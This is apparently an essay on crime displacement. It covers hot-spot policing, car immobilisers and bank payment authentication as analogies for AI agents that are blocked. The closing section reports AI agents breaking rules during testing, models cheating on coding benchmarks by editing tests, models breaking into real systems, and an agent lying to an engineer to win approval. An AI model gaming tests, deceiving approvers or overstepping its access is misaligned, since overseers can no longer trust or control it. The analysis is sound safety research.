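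An earlier version of the paper, *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019), estimates that the extra attention prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while the total across the city rose by about 800, or 2%. That implies roughly 900 additional crimes on other streets. Property crime rose by about 990 overall and violent crime fell by about 177. None of these totals was statistically significant, and the 90% confidence interval for the overall change included zero, so the experiment may not have displaced any crime. But the difference between property and violent crime was significant, and the published version rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

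The obvious explanation is motive, since people who offend for money are more likely to carry on elsewhere than people who offend out of emotion. Blattman and colleagues suggest this, and it fits the difference between robbery and assault in Newark. They also point to drug traffickers in Mexico, who moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement tightened, and to drunk drivers in India, who took other roads to avoid checkpoints. If this explanation is right, a low average rate of displacement is a poor guide to how offenders with a persistent goal will behave.

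The size of the experiment also matters. More than 77,000 other streets lay within 250 metres of the experimental ones, so 900 extra crimes spread over them come to about one for every 86 streets in eight months. The median study of hot-spot policing has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, so an evaluator would have almost no chance of noticing so small a change. Low statistical power does not fully explain the disagreement with the reviews, though. It could explain why small studies fail to find displacement, but Braga and colleagues pooled 40 tests and found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

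Braga and colleagues also have specific objections to the Bogotá experiment. Many of its streets were so close together that extra patrols on one could have affected crime on another used for comparison. Blattman and colleagues had anticipated this problem and sorted streets by their distance from the treated ones, so that they could compare against unaffected streets. The second objection is harder to answer. The experiment's measures of property crime included robberies, which criminologists usually class as violent, and that blurs the contrast between the two categories. Braga and colleagues also object that the municipal services seem to have made little physical difference to the streets that received them. The evidence that violent crime fell is also weak. The abstract of the 2019 version highlighted a possible 5% fall in homicide and rape, but the abstract of the published version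 leaves it out.

The Bogotá results are a good reason to doubt that benefits usually spread, at least for theft. They are much weaker evidence that hardening a target leads offenders to try something different, because patrols make a street riskier for thieves without making its houses or cars harder to break into. Thieves also need no new skill to move to the next street.

### What an evaluator can miss

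Several of the older figures come from vote counting, in which a reviewer counts the studies for and against an effect regardless of their size. Suppose that in each of ten towns a new measure pushes 10 burglaries into a buffer area that normally has 50. As in the earlier example, a rise to 60 is well within the range of chance, so eight or nine of the ten evaluators would probably report no significant displacement. A reviewer counting votes would conclude that displacement is rare, even though it happened in every town. Combining the towns gives a rise from 500 to 600, which is very unlikely to be chance. The newer reviews avoid this mistake by pooling results, but mainly for displacement from one place to another.

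Mistakes can also make displacement look more common than it is. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed that it had moved to another corner. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the other market was smaller and sold heroin, and none of the former marijuana dealers worked there. A reviewer with only the crime figures might have recorded the heroin market as displacement.

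Short follow-up is a particular problem when studying changes of method, since offenders may need time to learn new ones. Kate Bowers, the co-author of the 2009 review, had earlier tracked how burglars entered houses once the alleys behind those houses were gated. After a delay, more burglars began entering from the front, but total burglary still fell substantially. The foot patrols in Philadelphia lasted 12 weeks. An evaluation that short could detect offenders moving to the next block, but it could easily miss any who took several months to learn a different kind of crime.

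Asking offenders what they did would help, but as of 2014 only two evaluations of such measures seem to have included interviews about moving elsewhere. One was the Jersey City study. The other covered a crackdown on street prostitution in London, after which many of the women gave up the trade. Both dealt with street markets, so they are weak evidence of what a burglar or a fraudster would do.

The most serious gap is unrecorded crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that offenders may move to another jurisdiction or switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, or seldom reported, such as shoplifting. Reviews may therefore understate displacement. Robert Barr and Ken Pease, who distinguished malign from benign displacement, were more pessimistic. Braga and colleagues quote their argument that if displacement were complete, some of the crime would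 fall outside the areas and types under study or be indistinguishable from normal variation, and "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue".

That would make the claim of total displacement impossible to refute, which is a weakness in the claim as well as in the research. Evaluators can still work out how much hidden crime it would take to overturn a given result. In the burglary example, the measure prevented 40 burglaries and the evaluator found 10 displaced offences. If those were also burglaries, and victims reported them just as often, the net gain of 30 would stand. If the offenders had instead switched to a kind of fraud that is reported to the police only a quarter as often, the 10 recorded offences would represent 40 actual ones, which would cancel the gain. Deception is especially likely to go unrecorded because victims who still believe the lie don't know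 there is a crime to report.

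## Did better locks on cars, aircraft and cash machines turn offenders on people?

Car theft is closer to the AI case than most of the crimes in those reviews. In the 1990s manufacturers made cars much harder to start without the key, which the owner still carried. Some thieves responded by stealing keys, mostly through burglary and seldom by force. This shift was much smaller than the fall in car theft.

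### The engine immobiliser

Thieves used to start many cars by hot-wiring them, or bypassing the ignition lock. An electronic immobiliser disables the engine unless a chip in the key sends a coded signal. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory on all new cars from October 1998. This created a natural experiment, because the rule applied to cars based on when they were made rather than how much they appealed to thieves.

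In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used Dutch data on 24 car models in which the immobiliser became standard at various dates between 1995 and 1998. They compared the theft rates of cars built before and after the change, allowing for each car's age and model and the year of the theft. The device reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%, but thefts of older cars without it rose by about 26%, so the researchers put the net reduction at 46%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowers the net figure to 40%. It also estimates that preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, a cost of 1,700 euros.

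Subtracting one percentage from the other is only a rough guide, because they apply to different cars. If all cars start with the same risk and a quarter have immobilisers, a 72% fall in thefts of those cars cuts total thefts by 18%, but a 26% rise among the rest adds almost 20%. Displacement to unprotected cars could therefore cancel the whole gain in the early years.

Something like this happened in Britain with an earlier device, the steering lock. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973 after the locks became compulsory on them, but the overall theft rate hardly changed. Something similar may have happened in Australia with immobilisers. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a report for the British Home Office, notes that Australian vehicle theft kept rising until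 2001, about a decade after they first appeared. Once half of all vehicles had one, thefts fell by 46% in five years.

In Britain, *Aging Vehicles* (Brown and Thomas, 2003) also found that compulsory immobilisers reduced theft. Some thefts shifted to older cars and, more surprisingly, to newer ones, but the overall gain outweighed these shifts.

The most dramatic result comes from the United States, where General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most frequently stolen models in 1986. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) compared these models with similar ones that did not get the device. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, thefts of new cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 per thousand among the models that got immobilisers, and from 4.5 to 4.3 among the others. That is a fall of 77% relative to the matched models, which Farrell rounds to 80%. Theft rates for Chryslers and Hondas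 rose for a time, probably because some thieves switched to them.

Farrell also argues that the immobiliser explains the entire fall in American car theft over three decades, and that the Dutch estimate is too low. Morgan and colleagues attribute only a quarter to a half of the fall in England and Wales to the device. Thefts there peaked in 1993, when only about one vehicle in twenty had an immobiliser, and at first thefts of cars without any security fell as sharply as thefts of protected cars. Farrell responds that manufacturers protected the riskiest models first, so a few devices could prevent many thefts. That may explain the early fall among protected cars, but it explains the fall among unprotected ones less convincingly.

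### Where thieves got the keys

For some years a thief who wanted a protected car usually needed the key. According to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves commonly took keys from car showrooms, jackets in restaurants, changing rooms and owners' homes. They could also haul the car away on a truck. Carjacking, taking a car from its driver by force or threats, remained very rare.

A 2004 Home Office study by Levesley and colleagues, which Morgan and colleagues summarise, found that thieves in Northumbria and Greater Manchester had used keys to take 85% of the stolen cars registered after 1997. They most often got the keys through burglary. But the 85% is a share of a much smaller number of thefts, so it doesn't show that nearly all the thieves who would have defeated the ignition went after owners' keys instead.

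This figure and two others give a rough idea of the size of the shift. In 1995, thieves used a key in about 9% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales, so of every 100 thefts before immobilisers, about 91 were done without one. If the device reduced thefts by 72%, as in the Netherlands, 28 would remain. If 85% of those involved a key, 24 would be with a key and 4 without. Thefts without a key would have fallen by 87 and thefts with one would have risen by 15, replacing about 17% of the thefts prevented. The three figures describe different places and cars, so the true percentage could be quite different.

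There is some evidence that the people stealing car keys from homes were car thieves who had changed their methods, rather than ordinary burglars who happened to find keys. Bond compared 110 offenders who had burgled homes for car keys with 110 regular burglars and found that the first group were more likely to have earlier convictions for vehicle theft. We would expect this if car thieves had taken up burglary, although some may have done both all along.

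Trickery is harder to measure. In *Key to Auto Theft*, Copes and Cherbonneau (2006) interviewed car thieves about how they got keys, and some had used fraud, as well as burglary and robbery. Interviews like these show that some thieves deceive owners, but not how often.

Official figures give a better idea of how often thieves used stealth rather than force. ChiswickW4's *Key To Preventing Car Theft Begins At Home*, a local news report, cites a parliamentary answer covering England and Wales in 2008/09. Thieves took more than 19,400 cars after burgling homes for the keys, 19% more than the year before. They took another 2,700 keys by robbery, slightly fewer than the previous year. About seven in eight of these thefts involved burglary, in which a thief may never meet the owner.

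### A rising share and a rising number

The table below shows both the number of vehicle thefts with a key in England and Wales and their share of all vehicle thefts. The totals are police counts, and the share is the proportion of victims in a national survey who said the thief had used a key. Morgan and colleagues report both series, and multiplying them gives the last two columns.

| Year | Recorded thefts | Share with a key | Implied thefts with a key | Implied thefts without |
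|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 508,450 | 9% | 46,000 | 463,000 |
| 1999 | 374,081 | 8% | 30,000 | 344,000 |
| 2003 | 291,858 | 12% | 35,000 | 257,000 |
| 2008 | 147,238 | 29% | 43,000 | 105,000 |
| 2013 | 75,330 | 46% | 35,000 | 41,000 |

The share of car thefts committed with a key rose fivefold between 1995 and 2013, but the implied number of these thefts was lower in 2013 than in 1995. The share rose almost entirely because other car thefts collapsed.

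The numbers in the fourth column are very uncertain. The 46% for 2013 is based on only 43 victims, so with sampling error alone the true share could be from about 31% to 61%, or between 23,000 and 46,000 thefts. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, suggests that the number did rise at first. In the survey, the share of car and van thefts involving a key rose from 7% in 1997 to 12% in 2001–02, while all vehicle thefts fell from 370,000 to 315,000. Multiplying these gives a rise from 26,000 to 38,000, but the shares are based on perhaps 11 victims in the first survey and 26 in the second.

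More seriously, the police counts leave out the thefts at issue. When a burglar takes the keys and then the car, the police record a burglary, and Britain's statistics office notes that carjackings count as robberies (ONS, 2017). If the table includes none of the 22,100 such burglaries and robberies from 2008/09, thieves used keys to take about 65,000 vehicles that year. The 1995 total would also be higher than the table shows, but no comparable count exists.

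Local figures are clearer. Carden reports that in Merseyside, burglaries for car keys rose in number and as a share of all home burglaries between 2005/06 and 2010/11, while the total number of home burglaries fell by 31.5%. By 2010, burglaries for car keys made up 13.3% of all home burglaries. Because burglary as a whole was falling, this rise is hard to explain except as a response to better car security.

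These figures allow a second estimate of displacement. Recorded vehicle thefts in 2008 were about 450,000 below their 1993 peak. If immobilisers accounted for a quarter to a half of that fall, they were preventing 113,000 to 225,000 thefts a year. Even if none of the 22,100 burglaries and robberies would have happened without immobilisers, they amount to only 10–20% of the prevented thefts. This estimate omits keys taken in other ways, such as from a jacket in a restaurant, but it is close to the 17% from the earlier calculation.

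Displacement of that size could still undo much of the benefit if the new crimes were serious enough. Suppose that burgling a home for the keys does three times as much harm as an ordinary car theft, and a robbery does fifteen times as much. The 22,100 offences would then do as much harm as nearly 99,000 car thefts, cancelling between 44% and 88% of the gain. Robberies would be only an eighth of the offences but cause about two fifths of that harm. Morgan and colleagues don't estimate the harm, but they agree that some of the remaining thieves switched to more harmful methods.

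### Easier machines first

When immobilisers appeared, thieves first moved to older cars, which they could still hot-wire. Morgan and colleagues say thieves turned to burglary to get keys around 2000, when about half of all vehicles had immobilisers. The initial move to older cars fits the advice to look for the easiest change an offender could make, since stealing them required no new skill. An evaluation in the mid-1990s would therefore have found the change of target but probably missed the later change of method.

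The pattern seems to have partly reversed when thieves found new ways around the electronics. Many newer cars unlock and start when they detect the owner's key fob nearby, and thieves can relay the signal from a fob inside the house. In later official figures cited by the insurer Aviva, thieves got into 36% of stolen vehicles by manipulating the signal from a remote locking device and 24% by using a key or fob. *1 in 5 stolen cars taken using looted keys* (2023), from the motoring website Honest John, gives a similar share for keys and reports that total thefts rose by 25% in a year, to 130,389. A fifth of that total would be about 26,000 thefts using keys, no more than in the late 1990s.

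The sources count these thefts differently, so the decline from 46% is approximate. Still, it suggests that stealing the owner's key was a second choice for many thieves, who went back to a technical method once one was available.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

Airport screening is a test of displacement among offenders with much stronger motives. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler reported in 1993 that after airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings became less common but some other attacks increased, including other kinds of hostage-taking. Metal detectors make it harder to bring a gun onto an aircraft, but a group that wants hostages as leverage over a government can also seize an embassy or kidnap an official on the way to work.

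The finding comes from changes in attacks over time, so political events in the same years could have contributed to it. Hijackers were also threatening people before airports had the detectors, so the case is a poor match for a shift from machines to people. A closer parallel would be a hijacker who deceived or bribed the airport staff operating the detector. Still, the case suggests that offenders with a persistent goal may accept a quite different method of reaching it.

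### When no shift appeared

Other security measures reduced crime without any detected shift to other offences. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that after New York City and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes connected with the machines fell, with no sign of an increase in bank or other robberies. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no shift to a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up.

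Neither cash machine robbery nor cheque fraud is a clear example of a hardened device leaving a person as the easier target. A robber at a cash machine usually targets a customer who has just withdrawn money, so better security there protects the person as well as the machine. A cheque fraudster already relies on deceiving whoever accepts the cheque, and an identity check makes that deception harder rather than blocking a technical attack.

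British post offices installed barriers to stop robbers from threatening staff across the counter. Some robbers switched from threatening staff to attacking the barriers with sledgehammers, mostly without success. The Center calls the barriers a "broad-spectrum" measure, meaning one that also defeats likely variations on the old method.

Mobile phones are a better comparison with cars, because the owner of a locked phone can still open it. In 2013 Apple introduced a lock that made a stolen iPhone much less useful without the owner's password, and almost 80% of iPhones had the new software within three months. Morgan and colleagues report that over the following year, recorded theft from the person in England and Wales fell by 24%. Thieves could have forced owners to unlock their phones, but robbery seems to have fallen slightly too. One year may have been too short for thieves to develop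 new methods, and they could have changed what they stole or how they treated their victims in ways the totals don't show.

### Commitment and access

Some car thieves began targeting owners for their keys, but most of the prevented thefts were not replaced by other crimes. This is partly because thieves could switch only if they wanted a car badly enough to commit a harder crime and someone had a key worth taking.

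The evidence on whether more committed thieves carried on is suggestive but mixed. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, reports that compulsory immobilisers reduced vehicle theft in Western Australia by an estimated 8% a year. The evaluators attributed this to fewer thefts for joyriding, with no comparable fall in theft by professionals. In England and Wales, the share of stolen vehicles that owners got back fell sharply at about the time immobilisers became common. This would make sense if joyriders had given up while professionals carried on, because joyriders usually abandon cars where they can be found. But Morgan and colleagues also cite Dutch evidence that immobilisers greatly reduced thefts of cars that were never recovered, so many professionals evidently gave up too, or at least stole fewer cars.

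Access alone is not enough either, as the iPhone case suggests. How much the offender needs the person with access to cooperate probably matters too. A car key works for anyone who holds it, so a burglar can take it while the owner is asleep. That is still an attack on the owner's security, but it involves no manipulation. It is closer to stealing a password than to talking an engineer into approving a request. The drug traffickers in Rotterdam needed some of their insiders to bypass checks for them. They also had far more to gain than a joyrider.

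With so few cases, it would be easy to find a pair of conditions that fits them all, and nobody has tested this pair by predicting where a shift will occur. The car thefts also don't show what happens when the person with access must actively take part, as a bank customer does when authorising a payment. An offender can't steal that authorisation the way he can steal car keys, so he has to deceive the customer, threaten him or get his cooperation some other way.

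## Did stronger payment security turn fraudsters to deceiving customers?

Bank payments are the closest human case to an AI agent that needs a person's approval. Since 2020, European law has made it much harder to pay from someone else's account without that person's help, but fraudsters can still persuade the real customer to pay. This kind of fraud has grown. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, and the main official figures start too late to show how much of it is fraud displaced by the stronger security.

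### What authentication checks

Strong customer authentication is the legal requirement that customers prove who they are in two different ways before an electronic payment goes through. Britain has kept the rule since leaving the EU. The customer enters the amount and the payee, and the bank then asks for at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows (such as a password), something the customer has (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the bank also generates a code that works only for that amount and payee, a technique called dynamic linking. If the customer approves and the evidence is valid, the bank sends the money.

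A thief with only a stolen password fails the second check, and malicious software that changes the payee invalidates the code. But suppose a caller claims to work for the bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move £5,000 to a "safe account". The customer knows the password, holds the phone and approves the correct amount and payee. The payment correctly passes every check, because authentication confirms who is paying, not whether someone has lied to them. An engineer who logs in securely to approve an AI agent's request is in much the same position if the agent has lied about what the request is for.

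The rule also exempts some payments, many of them contactless. In 2024, banks applied strong authentication to about 77% of the value of credit transfers (payments sent directly from one bank account to another), but to only 40% of the number of electronic card payments.

### Card fraud and credit transfers in Europe

These percentages come from joint statistics that the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish for the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus three neighbouring countries. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts total fraud in 2024 at €4.2 billion, 17% more than the year before. The EBA (2025) puts it at €3.4 billion in 2022 and €3.5 billion in 2023. Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or two cents in every thousand euros. That figure is too rounded to show a modest change, and the rate for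 credit transfers did rise between 2023 and 2024.

Authentication seems to work against the fraud it was designed to stop. Authenticated card payments had lower fraud rates than unauthenticated ones. Card fraud was also about 17 times as common in payments to payees outside the area, where authentication may not be required, as in domestic payments. Payments to distant sellers are probably riskier even with authentication, so authentication doesn't explain all of that difference.

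Deception is now the main problem for credit transfers. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 57% of the value of fraudulent transfers in the first half of 2022, and its share rose every half-year to reach 76% in the second half of 2024. Total credit transfer fraud grew by 24% between 2023 and 2024, to €2.5 billion, while the share due to manipulation rose from 65% to 74%. Multiplying these figures suggests that losses from manipulation rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while other credit transfer fraud fell only slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. The share therefore rose mainly because manipulation grew, unlike the share of car thefts committed with a key, which rose mainly because other methods collapsed.

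The contrast with cards fits the idea that authentication pushes fraudsters toward deception. Where banks authenticate most of the money, fraudsters mainly deceive the payer. With cards, where many payments still go through without strong authentication, manipulation accounts for less than a tenth of fraud by value, and criminals mostly use stolen card details. The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals test large numbers of cards and look for purchases that go through without strong authentication. Car thieves similarly moved to older cars before they started stealing keys. Chip and PIN, an earlier improvement in card security, had a comparable effect, as criminals typically use counterfeit cards in countries that have yet to adopt it.

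But credit transfers also often have higher spending limits than cards, so a single successful lie can bring in far more. The average fraudulent transfer in 2024 was worth €2,155, compared with €76 for cards. A fraudster might well prefer to have victims send transfers even if neither kind of payment required authentication.

Authenticated credit transfers had higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB say this is probably because banks apply authentication to riskier or larger payments. Deception would produce the same pattern, since a manipulated customer passes the check. In Latvia, 89% of fraudulent electronic payments had passed strong authentication. A summary of figures from the Bank of Latvia (2026) treats this as evidence that fraudsters mainly manipulate payers, but that inference depends on what share of all payments were authenticated. If customers authenticated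 about 89% of all payments, the same figure would result from fraud that was equally common with and without the check.

### Authorised and unauthorised fraud in Britain

The British figures are less suggestive of a steady shift. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, calls fraud "authorised" when a deceived customer makes the payment and "unauthorised" when somebody else does. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives these losses:

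| Year | Unauthorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | £420.7m |
| 2021 | £730.4m | £583.2m |
| 2022 | £726.9m | £485.2m |
| 2023 | £708.7m | £459.7m |
| 2024 | £744.2m | £484.0m |
| 2025 | £703.4m | £576.4m |

Authorised fraud jumped in 2021, during the pandemic, then fell for two years before rising again, though in 2025 it was still slightly below its 2021 peak. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier, while unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million.

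Losses from impersonating banks or the police fell in 2025 to £55.5 million, their lowest level since 2020, even though displacement would most obviously increase this type of deception. A criminal who used to break into bank accounts probably already has customers' details and knows how banks communicate with them, so posing as the bank should be an easy next step. The growth came from scams in which victims pay the person they meant to pay: investment, purchase and romance scams, and those that demand an advance fee for a promised benefit. Losses from these scams rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Someone who runs a fake investment scheme may never have tried to break into an account.

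Fraudsters may then have switched from one kind of deception to another. UK Finance suggests that payee-name checks and warnings help to catch payments that a criminal has redirected, such as a house deposit meant for a solicitor, but help less when the victim trusts the payee. Redirected payments fell from more than half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. However, losses from these scams fell by only about £21 million between 2024 and 2025, while losses from other scams grew by about £113 million, so a one-for-one switch can't explain most of that growth.

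Some fraud counted as unauthorised also depends on manipulating the customer. Many banks send a one-time passcode to the customer's phone as part of authentication. UK Finance reports that criminals often trick customers into revealing these codes, then use them to make a purchase or to register the victim's card in a digital wallet. The loss counts as unauthorised because the criminal makes the payment.

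This is the clearest evidence that criminals responded to authentication, because nobody could trick customers into revealing passcodes before banks started using them. It is still unclear how much deception authentication added. Criminals already tricked people into revealing passwords and card numbers, and some may have just started asking for passcodes too.

Authentication seems to have made card fraud less profitable. UK Finance credits it with reducing the average loss per case, which for all card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. But there were 3.8 million cases in 2025, 44% more than in 2018, although total losses were 11% lower. Many fraudsters evidently responded by stealing smaller amounts from more people rather than giving up on cards.

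### What else could have raised deception

The timing is one reason to look for other causes. The authentication requirement dates from 2020, but the share of credit transfer fraud due to manipulation rose from 57% to 76% between 2022 and 2024, when there was no comparable new requirement. Fraudsters may have needed time to learn, but a delayed response to the 2020 requirement is hard to tell apart from a response to something later.

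Instant payments are one possible explanation, because they leave less time to notice a scam before the money is gone. In the EU countries with usable data, the number of instant transfers grew by 98% between early 2022 and late 2024, while the number of fraudulent ones grew by 175%. A larger share of instant transfers was therefore fraudulent, which fits this explanation. However, the value of instant transfers grew by 74% and the value of fraud on them by only 59%, so fraud made up a smaller share of the money sent. The value of fraud on ordinary credit transfers also rose by a third, so speed cannot be the whole explanation. These figures cover all fraud on such transfers, including cases where nobody deceived the payer.

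More online commerce would also produce more deception. About two thirds of British authorised fraud cases in 2025 began online. In the first half of 2026, purchase scams, in which the goods usually never arrive or don't exist, made up 69% of cases but only £66 million of the £316 million lost. The growth of online shopping may therefore explain much of the increase in cases, but it explains the losses less well, because victims lost almost twice as much to investment scams as to purchase scams.

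Changes in how people report and classify fraud could also create an apparent shift. UK Finance records a loss when someone confirms the fraud, which for an investment or romance scam can be years after the first payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud, which gives those victims more reason to report it. In the European data, some banks put cases in the wrong category. Revisions can also be large. The EBA (2024) first put 2022 fraud at €4.3 billion, about €0.9 billion more than its later figure. That difference is larger than the increase between 2023 and 2024, which is why the EBA and ECB warn against comparing editions.

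The half-yearly totals are volatile too. Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), reports fraud of €45.2 million in the first half of 2025, €70 million in the second and €50.8 million in the first half of 2026. Changes in authentication rules are unlikely to explain this swing.

Finally, scams have probably become easier to run. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the security companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using AI to personalise and automate their approaches. They also report a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Both companies sell fraud detection, so they benefit if the threat looks serious, but their explanation is plausible. In the earlier model of what a route is worth, such tools reduce the effort of deceiving someone and may raise the chance of success. Fraudsters would then deceive more people even if breaking into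 accounts had not become harder.

Cheaper tools and displacement could also reinforce each other. A thief who broke into bank accounts and found deception too much work in 2020 might switch to it in 2025 because software does most of the talking. In that case, neither the better security nor the tools would have been enough alone, so it would make little sense to divide the increase between them.

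### A comparison that could separate them

The best test would compare countries that introduced strong authentication at different times. Suppose country A introduces it in 2020 and country B in 2023. By 2022, annual losses from payer manipulation have risen from €100 million to €130 million in A and from €100 million to €120 million in B. Both countries have had the same growth in online commerce and the same new scam tools, which explain €20 million of A's increase. Authentication may explain the other €10 million. If losses from other types of fraud fell by €50 million more in A than in B, manipulation has replaced a fifth of the fraud that authentication prevented.

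A second rise in B after 2023 would make displacement much more likely, because the other causes would be unlikely to follow both timetables. Researchers could make the same comparison between banks, or between types of payment that the rule covered at different times. They would have to account separately for instant payments, which have also spread at different speeds in different countries.

The main official series start too late for this test. Complete European data begin in 2022, two years after the legal requirement, and UK Finance has no comparable figures for authorised fraud before 2020. Comparing payments inside and outside the European Economic Area gives some idea of how much authentication reduces fraud, but doesn't show what blocked fraudsters do next. A convincing answer would need older records, perhaps from individual banks, that classify deception and technical attacks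 consistently.

The spread of payee-name checks may allow another test. The checks became mandatory for most euro-area banks in October 2025, so EU countries outside the euro could serve as a comparison. This would test whether fraudsters switch from one kind of scam to another, rather than whether they earlier moved from breaking into accounts to deceiving the owners, but it would still help show how readily they change methods.

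### How large the shift could be

Without a comparison group, the apparent size of the shift depends heavily on the starting year. Between 2020 and 2025, British unauthorised losses fell by about £80 million and authorised losses rose by about £156 million. If those changes were entirely due to displacement, deception added almost twice as much in losses as security prevented. If the comparison starts in 2021, unauthorised losses fell by £27 million and authorised losses by £7 million, which shows no sign of displacement.

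The fall in losses is also a poor measure of the fraud prevented, because unauthorised fraud would probably have grown without better security. UK Finance estimates that banks stopped £1.68 billion of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. The increase in authorised fraud since 2020 equals about 9% of that amount. If all authorised fraud in 2025 had been displaced from unauthorised fraud, the displaced amount would still equal only 34%. Adding all £423.5 million of remote purchases made with stolen card details, as though every one had involved tricking a customer out of a passcode, raises the figure to 60%.

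These percentages suggest that any displacement was partial, but this assumes that the £1.68 billion is roughly what criminals would otherwise have stolen. A fraudster whose payment fails may try again several times, and the banks may count each attempt. If less than 60% of the blocked amount would have been lost, the extreme case would amount to total displacement. On the other hand, the £1.68 billion leaves out fraud that nobody attempted because authentication made it pointless. It also includes fraud stopped by other means, such as software that spots unusual payments, so it doesn't measure the effect of authentication alone.

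Whether a shift of this size increases harm overall depends on the type of fraud that deception replaces. In 2025 the average authorised fraud cost £2,323, about 15 times the average card fraud, so one new deception for every 15 card frauds prevented would cancel the savings. But unauthorised fraud through online, mobile and telephone banking averaged £2,773, so a criminal who switched from breaking into bank accounts to deceiving their owners would do slightly less financial damage per case.

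The victims may also be worse off because they bear more of the loss. In the European Economic Area in 2024, customers bore about 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud but 38% of losses from card fraud.

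## Which findings about human offenders carry over to an AI model?

When one way of committing a crime is blocked, human offenders often give up because the alternative takes skills they lack, is unfamiliar, needs more time than they have or could get them punished. Some also find a legal way to get what they want. A few of these limits barely apply to AI agents, while others may apply more strongly to them than to people. Developers also run many copies of the same model at once, which has no real equivalent among human offenders.

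### Which theories fit AI incidents

The most systematic comparison so far is *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), by two criminologists at Georgetown University. They collected 18 publicly documented cases from February to September 2026 in which AI agents broke rules without a person directing them to, mostly during training and safety testing. Each researcher coded every case independently, and they rated how well 11 families of criminological theory matched the record. A theory "fits" if a primary source directly documents what the theory describes, is a "partial" match if the evidence is indirect or comes only from controlled settings, and "breaks down" if it needs an assumption that the record contradicts.

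Theories about opportunity and guardianship fit AI models best. Routine activity theory holds that crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. It leaves out what the offender feels, so it applies easily to an agent that finds an exposed password on an unmonitored network. Rational choice theory fits only partly, because the agents compared options and changed tactics but suffered none of the consequences. Theories that explain crime by frustration or weak social bonds mostly don't apply, since nobody can show that an agent has either.

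The sample can't show what caused the incidents or how common they are. It includes an incident only if something went wrong, somebody noticed and somebody published an account. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that they have no cases in which an agent behaved well, and that only one of their sources recorded the number of test runs. They also accept that technical explanations, such as flawed rewards in training, account for several incidents at least as well as criminological explanations do.

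The missing cases are a particular problem for studying displacement. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to several sequences in which an agent met an obstacle and tried something else, but an agent that met an obstacle and stopped would rarely have made the news. We therefore can't tell from their cases how often a blocked agent tries something else. Their ratings are still a good reason to use situational prevention to look for weak points around an AI agent. Displacement is usually limited among people, but whether it will be as limited among AI agents depends on why people stop.

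### Skill, familiarity and time

Lack of skill is probably the weakest limit on an AI agent. Few of the people who made fake 50p coins for the London Underground could have made fake £1 coins, but a model that can find a flaw in software can also write a plausible email. It learns both skills in the same training, so it doesn't have to spend months acquiring the second when it can no longer use the first.

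However, a model with several skills doesn't necessarily use them all. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave AI agents coding tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated in four different ways, using each at least 14% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, although they could surely have managed the other methods. Making the test files read-only was particularly effective against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1. The model still cheated sometimes by other methods, but it evidently didn't replace every blocked edit with another trick.

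Familiarity could make a blocked agent more or less likely to manipulate people. An agent usually starts a task knowing nothing about the particular company, so the company's staff may be no less familiar to it than the computer systems. If its permissions allow, it can read years of messages in a few minutes and learn who approves what. But coding agents get far more practice at running commands than at persuading engineers, so a blocked agent may try other technical routes before it tries to manipulate a person.

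An agent can also keep trying for as long as its computing budget lasts, whereas a burglar who has failed at three houses might go home. In a 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Lemieux and Abouzeid think this persistence is where theories of low self-control, which expect offenders to be impulsive, transfer least well.

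That budget is still a limit, and dealing with people may use up the available time quickly. A program responds to a probe in seconds, but an engineer might not answer a message until the next morning. An agent that retains nothing between tasks also can't spend weeks building trust, unless it finds somewhere to leave notes for itself.

### Fear of punishment

An AI agent has no money or freedom to lose. In the earlier worked example, 60 of the 100 offenders gave up because deceiving someone was worth −5 to them after subtracting an expected penalty of 10. Without the penalty, deception would be worth +5 to them, so all 100 would switch to it and 30 would succeed instead of 12.

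AI models may differ from people less than this suggests. The burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed worried more about being seen than about legal penalties. Detection can matter to an AI model too, because a model that is caught usually fails at what it was trying to do.

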